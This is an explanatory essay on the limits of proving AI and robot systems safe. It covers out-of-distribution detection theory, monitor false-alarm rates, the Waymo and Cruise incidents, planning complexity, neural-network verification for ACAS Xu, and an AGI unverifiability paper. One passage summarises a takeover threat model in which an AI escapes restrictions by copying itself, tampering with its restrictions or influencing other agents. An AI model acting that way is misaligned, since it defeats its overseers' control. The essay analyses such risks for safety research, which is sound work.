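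The assumption that the camera detects everything nearby is much harder to check. If the camera misses a child, its output is the same as for an empty footpath. A laser scanner can expose the mistake only if it detects the child. Seshia and colleagues reported in 2017 that extracting assumptions a system can monitor was feasible "in simple cases". *Introspective Environment Modeling*, a later paper by Seshia, formalises the search for such assumptions and describes an approach to a simplified version of the problem.

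### Dietterich's objection and Manheim's reply

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised the problem of perception in his comment on David Manheim's proposal for a provably safe car. Safety engineers traditionally start from the failure rates of components such as brakes and landing gear, which works well for known hazards. A perception system must also measure its own uncertainty, so the car can drive cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers this measurement problem solved for familiar conditions, but not for objects unlike anything in the training data.

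Dietterich's reasoning concerns the representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an image. If familiar objects get one range of numbers and unfamiliar objects another, standard statistical methods can learn the familiar range and flag everything else. But if a new kind of scooter gets almost the same numbers as a parked pram, no method that uses only those numbers can separate the two. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that a representation will keep unknown objects apart from known ones. He thinks engineers can at best capture all the variation they know about, and he recommends large pretrained vision models for this. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require knowing exactly what we don't know.

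Manheim agreed with this in general but denied that it undermines his narrower claim about cars that do not cause accidents. He still considered it critical to find better ways of handling possibilities outside the model, which is partly why he supports infra-Bayesian research. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim renamed his post to reflect this.

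They also agree that safety requires work after deployment. Dietterich recommends safety engineer Nancy Leveson's approach, in which an organisation keeps looking for anomalies and near misses, finds their causes and changes the design. Budget cuts and staff turnover also count as hazards under this approach.

Manheim's theorem still holds despite the objection, but it assumes that the sensors and the software that interprets them are correct, and satisfying that assumption raises most of Dietterich's problem again.

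### When a detector can learn to recognise the unknown

Dietterich stated the impossibility as a belief, but theorists have proved results about a precise version of the problem, called out-of-distribution detection. A learner sees only examples of known cases, then has to tell known from unknown cases in a mixture of both. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when any algorithm can learn to do this. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown cases under consideration.

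*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends an earlier paper, shows that detection is not learnable without restrictions, because known and unknown cases may overlap. It can remain unlearnable even when they don't overlap. Detection is learnable in some settings, for example when unknown images clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

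Detection can fail even when known and unknown cases don't overlap. Suppose the known cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unknown case is a single number in that range that never occurs among them. The known examples don't reveal which number it is. A detector that flags a tenth of the range will raise false alarms on a tenth of the known cases, and if the missing number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the detector has only a one-in-ten chance of catching it. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use "everything except one number" rules to disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists in a class simple enough for ordinary learning. They also identify which further assumptions help.

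| What the designer knows in advance | Can a detector learn from enough examples? | Is there a number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown cases don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of at least a given size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known cases fit in a region of given size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one group changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
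| They don't overlap, and the known cases fill a region without dents or holes | Not in general | No |
| The same, and the known cases have a continuous distribution | Yes | Not in general |

For the second row, if every unknown case is more than 0.1 away from every known one, the detector can accept anything within 0.1 of an example and flag the rest. It never misses an unknown case, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the known region. If each case has two measurements and the known cases fill a square with sides of length 1, covering the square takes at least 32 examples. With 20 measurements, it takes at least 4 × 10²¹. Real images are less spread out, so fewer examples may be enough. But the designer still has to know how far unknown cases are from known ones, which depends on objects nobody has seen.

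Some rules are much easier to learn. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for when learning is possible in a closely related problem, where the learner sees only positive examples and must choose its rule from a fixed class. Roughly, the learner needs a limited list of rules that fit the examples, and only a small fraction of those rules may accept any given case that the examples leave in doubt. The learner can then choose a rule from the list at random. Rules of the form "everything except one number" fail the condition, because almost every rule on any list accepts the number that is actually missing.

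A system can learn a rule of the form "every speed up to some limit is normal" from normal speeds alone, by using the highest speed it has seen as the limit. After 3,000 independent observations, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most one normal speed in 1,000 exceeds this learned limit. The learned limit is never above the true one, so the system never accepts a speed above the true limit. This is encouraging for the monitors Seshia and colleagues propose, which check particular measurable quantities. The result does not cover a condition such as "nothing unfamiliar is on the footpath", because that is not a threshold on one quantity.

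A learner can do more if it has recordings from the new environment, even without labels. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that either classify the new data with a guaranteed low error or reject it. Some learners reject the whole data set and others reject individual cases, and the paper shows how to convert the first kind efficiently into the second. It also gives evidence that no efficient algorithm exists, even for simple classes of rules, without assumptions about the training data or a learner that can request extra labels. The guarantee requires the correct label for each case to stay the same. If the label is "safe to drive on" and people in the new town step into the road more often, identical images may need different labels.

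A detector also cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether a change is harmless or dangerous. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical data, one with harmless drift and one with real outliers. A detector without labels must treat them alike, so keeping false alarms low under the drift limits how many of the outliers it can catch.

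Measurements on real images support Dietterich's concern about representations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector based on its representation ranked a dog as more unusual than a known image only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In tests of 14 larger image classifiers, detectors based on the classifiers' confidence missed over 60 per cent of unknown images on average when set to accept 95 per cent of known ones. Large-scale pretraining helped, as Dietterich expected, but some overlap between known and unknown images remained even in the largest model. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the unknown objects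 resembled the examples used to train that category.

### How many alarms are real

Even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms if departures from the model are rare. Suppose the footpath robot meets conditions its model doesn't cover on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these departures but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of normal trips. In 100,000 trips there are 100 departures, and the monitor catches 99 and misses one. The other 99,900 trips produce 999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real.

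The table compares this monitor with one that catches 40 per cent of departures and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal trips, roughly what Li and colleagues' image results would suggest.

| Departures | Monitor | Missed per 100,000 trips | False alarms per 100,000 trips | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 40% caught, 5% false alarms | 60 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
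| 1 trip in 100 | 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 10 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 trip in 100 | 40% caught, 5% false alarms | 600 | 4,950 | 7% |

If a robot can stop safely, 999 unnecessary stops in 100,000 trips matter little. They matter more if a person must attend to each alarm, because someone who finds that ten alarms in eleven are false may stop taking them seriously. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per trip is also hard to achieve. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 1,200 checks on a two-minute trip. If errors are independent, staying within that rate means raising a false alarm on only about one check in 120,000.

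The 99 per cent figure is the hardest to justify. Engineers can stage departures they have thought of, such as a dog on a lead or a blocked path, and count how many the monitor detects. But this count doesn't measure how the monitor will perform on departures they haven't thought of, which are the main reason for having it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affecting up to 130,000 customers put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes request a confirmation check first. So many requests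 came in at once that replies were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over.

On this account, the cars detected the dark signals, but the response failed. Asking for help works only while requests are few enough to answer. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receives five. If an outage raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that asks for help half an hour into the outage waits 30 minutes. The requests can overwhelm the team even if each one is sensible. Stanford CIS also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

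There was arguably also a detection failure at the fleet level. A car could recognise a dark signal without taking into account that the lights were out across much of the city. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively.

### The Cruise collision

In the Cruise case, the car's response to a collision injured someone. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

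Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Before the first collision, the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After the car itself hit her, it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it moved towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position.

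The car detected a collision but misclassified the type, so it chose the wrong response. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash because it clears the lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A fallback therefore also relies on assumptions about the environment, and a proof of safety has to include them.

The car would have avoided the dragging if it had been designed to stay still after any contact until a person had checked it. But stopped cars can block a street, as Waymo's did during the power cut. A car in traffic may have no single fallback that is safe after every surprise, so it needs some information about what has gone wrong. The slow delivery robot has an easier problem because it can usually just stop on a footpath.

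Leveson's approach depends on organisations learning from incidents, and the aftermath also shows how that can go wrong. Cruise said in its statement on the investigation that California had suspended the company's driverless permits partly because, according to the regulator, Cruise failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Koopman (2024), who examined the crash using the investigation's reports, notes that many Cruise leaders then lost their jobs and that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

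### What would settle the question

A field trial could settle much of the dispute for a particular robot. The designers would list every hazard they knew of, then freeze the model, the monitor and the fallback. The robot would work in a town that was new to it, and reviewers who didn't know when the monitor had raised an alarm would search recordings of every trip for departures from the model. They would then compare how often the monitor detected listed and unlisted hazards in time, and count any harm the fallback caused.

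If the robot caught and safely handled 300 unlisted departures in a row, we could be 95 per cent confident that it handles at least 99 per cent of such departures. At one departure per 1,000 trips, the trial would take about 300,000 trips. Success would be strong evidence for the three replies in places like that town, though we would learn little about disasters too rare to occur in the trial. If the monitor did much worse on unlisted hazards, its 99 per cent figure would apply only to hazards the designers had already thought of.

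A guarantee that covers rare disasters would also need a mathematical result, such as a proof that some representation keeps a known minimum gap between familiar street scenes and every unfamiliar scene that matters for safety. Garov and Chaudhuri's method would then provide a detector that misses none of those unfamiliar scenes. The image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested have no such gap, because their representations of known and unknown images overlap.

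## Which is the tighter limit, the model or the computation?

The case against faithful models includes the claim that how much computation a proof takes is a secondary concern as long as nobody can write the model. But some of the most discouraging theorems about MDPs and POMDPs hold even when the model is perfect. These theorems are easy to misread because most of them are about finding a policy, while a verifier usually has to check an existing policy.

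### Finding a policy and checking one

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Finding the best policy for an MDP whose states are all listed takes polynomial time, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis explain in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). In the footpath model, with four states and two actions, planning ten steps ahead takes at most 4 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 320 small calculations. The program works backwards from the last step and needs to store only one best action for each state and step.

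A robot that can't see the state has to base each action on everything it has observed so far. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) policies for five steps and 2¹⁰²³ for ten. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so a program can do it with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. Even unlimited computation before deployment would probably not, in general, produce an optimal policy that the robot could run efficiently.

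If the number of steps has no limit, the problem becomes undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no program can correctly answer, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The paper extended the proof to policies that must avoid certain states, which is the form many safety specifications take. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* gives the intuition that even a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, so the search may have to go through infinitely many plans. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a good enough one if it exists. If none exists, the program may run forever, and there is no general rule for when to give up.

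Checking a given policy is much easier. For a listed MDP, it means solving linear equations, as in the first footpath proof, and *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that this takes polynomial time. The method also works for a robot with a memory. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk pair every state of the world with every step of the robot's plan and treat the pairs as the states of a single Markov chain. A robot with ten memory settings on the four-state footpath gives 40 pairs, and so at most 40 equations. Because the plan doesn't need to use the full state, the method works even when the robot can't see everything. The undecidability theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying a particular robot with a finite memory, provided someone can list the states.

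Limiting the robot's memory makes the search for a policy easier too. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether a policy with little memory can bring the probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as desired. This problem has no known efficient solution, but a computer can always solve it given enough time. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* likewise finds that if the policy has to be small, planning a limited number of steps ahead falls into a class thought to be easier than PSPACE.

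Listing the states is often the harder condition to meet. Engineers usually describe a large model by its variables instead, such as "the ground is wet" or "the van door is open". A hundred yes-or-no variables fit on a couple of pages, but they give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit each of them once. The models of more than ten billion states that Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention in their survey correspond to only about 33 such variables. Littman and colleagues compare the two ways of writing an MDP:

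| Task | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Check a small plan that may repeat steps | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a small plan of this kind | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Find the best policy of any size | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |

In the middle column, the small plan is harder to find than the best policy because the size limit rules out a table with one action per state. EXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time method. All these results describe the worst case. In a practical model, most variables affect only a few others, and model checkers can reach billions of states only because they exploit this.

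### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, a well-known safety system, warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. Despite these theorems, its designers chose its warnings by solving a POMDP, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex*. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, recommends turns. It originally used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angle, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

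Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice at a point between two tests. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover every point. Each unit in such a network is either on, passing on a positive number unchanged, or off, replacing a negative number with zero. Once you know which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to solve. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and the general problem is NP-complete. The team's program, Reluplex, puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off for as long as possible. After it had settled about a tenth of the units, those often determined the states of the rest.

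| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days in total for the 41 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours in total |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |
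| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested | – |

Another proof about a single network took 50 hours. Computation was clearly the limit here, but it seems to be much less of a limit now. The same ten properties are now a standard test in an annual competition for verification programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers allow 116 seconds for each of the 186 cases, so the whole set fits into six hours. The winning program splits hard cases into easier ones and runs its calculations on graphics processors.

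Even in this example, some of the difficulty lay outside the computation. Reluplex correctly found that 35 networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice for a distant, slower aircraft. But the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the violation was later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary.

The proofs also cover only the network's output. Even if the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, the two aircraft may still collide, depending on how they move after the advice. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their method with earlier work on the lookup table that searched for regions where no collision can occur. This would require a model of flight, and a fairly simple one may be enough for two aircraft in open sky.

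The competition now includes a network with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for that network require only that small changes to the pixels of a given picture leave its label unchanged. They don't cover whether the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures contain a pedestrian, and faster verification has not made that definition easier to write.

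### Proofs that held while the system failed

Faults that remain after a system's proofs are finished suggest that the model is a tighter limit than computation. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. The developers had proved the central protocols correct, and none of the 16 bugs found were in those protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about how these behave, for example that a network never delivers the same message twice. Three more bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

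So about two-thirds of the faults came from assumptions about the environment, even though operating systems and networks have written interfaces. The exact share depends partly on where the researchers looked. The bugs in the tools also show that computation can produce wrong results as well as run out of resources. In the neural-network competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers also include a set of cases that all contain a hidden counterexample, to catch programs that claim to prove something false.

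The 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars is a similar case in a physical system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of certain faults in its own code. The proof did not cover the Martian atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. That reduction is well worth having on an expensive mission, but most of the risk comes from things the proof did not cover.

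A sceptic can take this argument much further in biology, where proving that a DNA machine never makes anything harmful would apparently require simulating what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an illness can last for years. The simulation would also need the body's starting state. Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about a million times as much. For this property there are no complete rules, no measurements to start from and not enough computing power, so it makes little sense to ask which limit is tightest.

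This argument doesn't count against the narrower proposal of a machine that only refuses to make listed pathogens. But even then, the proof has to apply to the actual machine in the laboratory. However fast the computer is, someone must still check that the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, just as the delivery company must check that the robot has the brakes described in the contract.

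### How a better model brings the computation back

A modeller who takes the earlier objections seriously will add whatever the footpath model lacks. Suppose the new version includes the hour of the day, four kinds of weather, five processor temperatures and ten levels for how often people come near. Each pedestrian is one of three kinds and stands in one of 100 places. The rival robot B has a memory of 20 yes-or-no entries.

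| Footpath model | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The original | 4 |
| With hour, weather, temperature and meeting rate | 19,200 |
| With one pedestrian added | 5.8 million |
| With five pedestrians | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| With robot B's memory as well | 5 × 10²² |

On a real footpath, the first obstacle is the lack of a model, but computation becomes an obstacle as soon as somebody starts to build one. With just three pedestrians, the model has more than ten billion states. Each addition makes the model more faithful, but a sixth pedestrian multiplies the number of states by 300.

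The modeller can save computation by merging states, for instance by recording only whether a pedestrian is near or far. The merged state "near" covers people at many distances, so it needs an interval of collision probabilities, as in a robust MDP. Finer divisions narrow the interval but take longer to check. Limited computing power therefore causes some of the pessimism of cautious models, and faster computers would reduce it. The stopping rule based on a maximum speed of 5 metres per second avoids this problem because it doesn't need to distinguish between pedestrians.

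Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, find the same tension in a far larger question. They ask what kind of model could test the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether the argument is right. Their method is to read off from an argument what a model must contain. If someone claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test the claim, however accurate it is otherwise. For the argument about extinction they arrive at four conditions:

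- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, must arise from more basic parts of the model and not be ready-made states.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in the model.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a possible way round restrictions on the AI. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or use effects its designers didn't know about.

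The four-state footpath fails all four of the conditions set by Kovarik and colleagues. "Collision" is a ready-made state, for example, and the robot can't take anything apart. But the footpath passes a further test, which is that a team of outstanding experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple MDPs and some kinds of poker pass it too. The real world fails, as do a simulation of it that runs on Newton's laws and every example used to illustrate the four conditions. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model rich enough to be informative may be too complex to analyse, in which case the risk might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

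They support this with examples and don't claim to have proved it. Their test is also demanding because it requires finding nearly optimal strategies, whereas the complexity results show that checking a fixed policy can be far easier. That helps less with a powerful AI than with a delivery robot, because nobody can write down the policy of a system that doesn't exist yet. An analyst has to reason about the best strategies such a system might find. Kovarik and colleagues accept that it may be possible to divide the question into separate problems with manageable models. A good candidate for such a problem is the proof that a piece of software opens no unauthorised connection, whatever the AI inside it does.

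Computation is therefore secondary only in the sense that a verifier dealing with a street runs into the modeling problem first. Even with a faithful model, the remaining work would not all be routine.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Verification therefore takes less human work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program checks every step and rejects a faulty proof. The proof of the seL4 microkernel took 11 person-years. If an AI could write a similar proof in a day, far more software could have one.

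The remaining time goes into deciding what to prove and what to assume. Suppose a company needs ten months to prove its robot safe and two months to study the footpath. If AI reduces the ten months to a day, the whole job takes about two months instead of twelve. Speeding up the proofs further can save at most that one day, and trust in the result then depends mainly on the specification and the assumptions, as ARIA also expects. The company may also have good reason to study the footpath for longer, because once it can prove almost anything about its model, it has more reason to check whether the model is right.

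Proofs that take little effort can still help with the modelling. If a proof rests on 20 assumptions, an engineer can have the AI attempt it 20 more times, leaving out a different assumption each time. Any assumption whose removal makes no difference needs no further checking, so the engineer can concentrate on the others. The engineer can also have the AI repeat the proof whenever new measurements come in, which matters if people keep adapting to the robot. But the proof can't provide evidence about the footpath, such as whether cyclists really stay below 5 metres per second.

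AI does not remove undecidability either. The theorem of Madani and colleagues applies to every program, including an AI that searches for policies. Such an AI may solve thousands of POMDPs that earlier software could not, but there will always be some for which it gives no answer or a wrong one. This is less serious for safety than it sounds, because a company that wants a proof for one robot doesn't need a method that works for all robots. If the AI finds no proof, the company can change the design or keep the robot in the depot, although nobody then learns whether the rejected robot was dangerous or just hard to analyse.

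### The 2026 impossibility paper

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability is the fundamental obstacle. He concludes that no AI can be both truly general and permanently certified as safe. His argument begins with Rice's theorem, from 1953. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

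The delivery robot illustrates the proof. For any program, we can write a controller that runs the program first and starts steering the robot correctly only once the program stops. This controller works if and only if the program stops. A verifier that worked for every controller could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle check any one fixed, finite system by going through all its possibilities. But he replies that this can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and that by a theorem of Trakhtenbrot no program can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite systems. He also uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can determine in advance whether a self-rewriting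 AI that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He argues that supervision by a second AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand the first AI fully would be just as hard to verify.

The core mathematics is standard, but the conclusion depends on the paper's requirement that a verifier judge every possible program, including the strange controller above. An engineer would refuse to install that controller. Engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, as the seL4 team did, without having to determine whether every program they reject is safe.

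The paper also allows the AI to rewrite itself in any way, and treats this freedom as part of being general. By that definition, a system that could do most office work but no longer changed what it computes would count as narrow. Gumbau Mezquita himself describes two alternatives, permitting only certain kinds of change or halting the AI after each change until a verifier has checked the new version. He regards both as sacrifices, since the first limits how the AI can improve and the second takes time. Many developers might accept both for a system that controls a power grid.

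He also proves that a system can satisfy a verifier at every stage while violating its specification all along, if the verifier sees only finitely many of the system's responses. The violations occur in cases the verifier doesn't see. This is a limit on testing, but it doesn't apply to proofs that use the system's code or structure. The Reluplex proofs cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within a continuous range, without trying the infinitely many combinations one at a time.

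The paper contains no model of an environment, and this is its most important feature for the dispute about open worlds. It defines safety as a property of the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Its theorems would hold even if the street were perfectly understood, so they are not evidence that streets are hard to model. Refuting them would not help anyone write a model of the environment either. With a perfect verifier, an engineer could confirm that a delivery robot slows down whenever its camera reports a person, but would still need a model of the footpath to work out how often the robot hits somebody.
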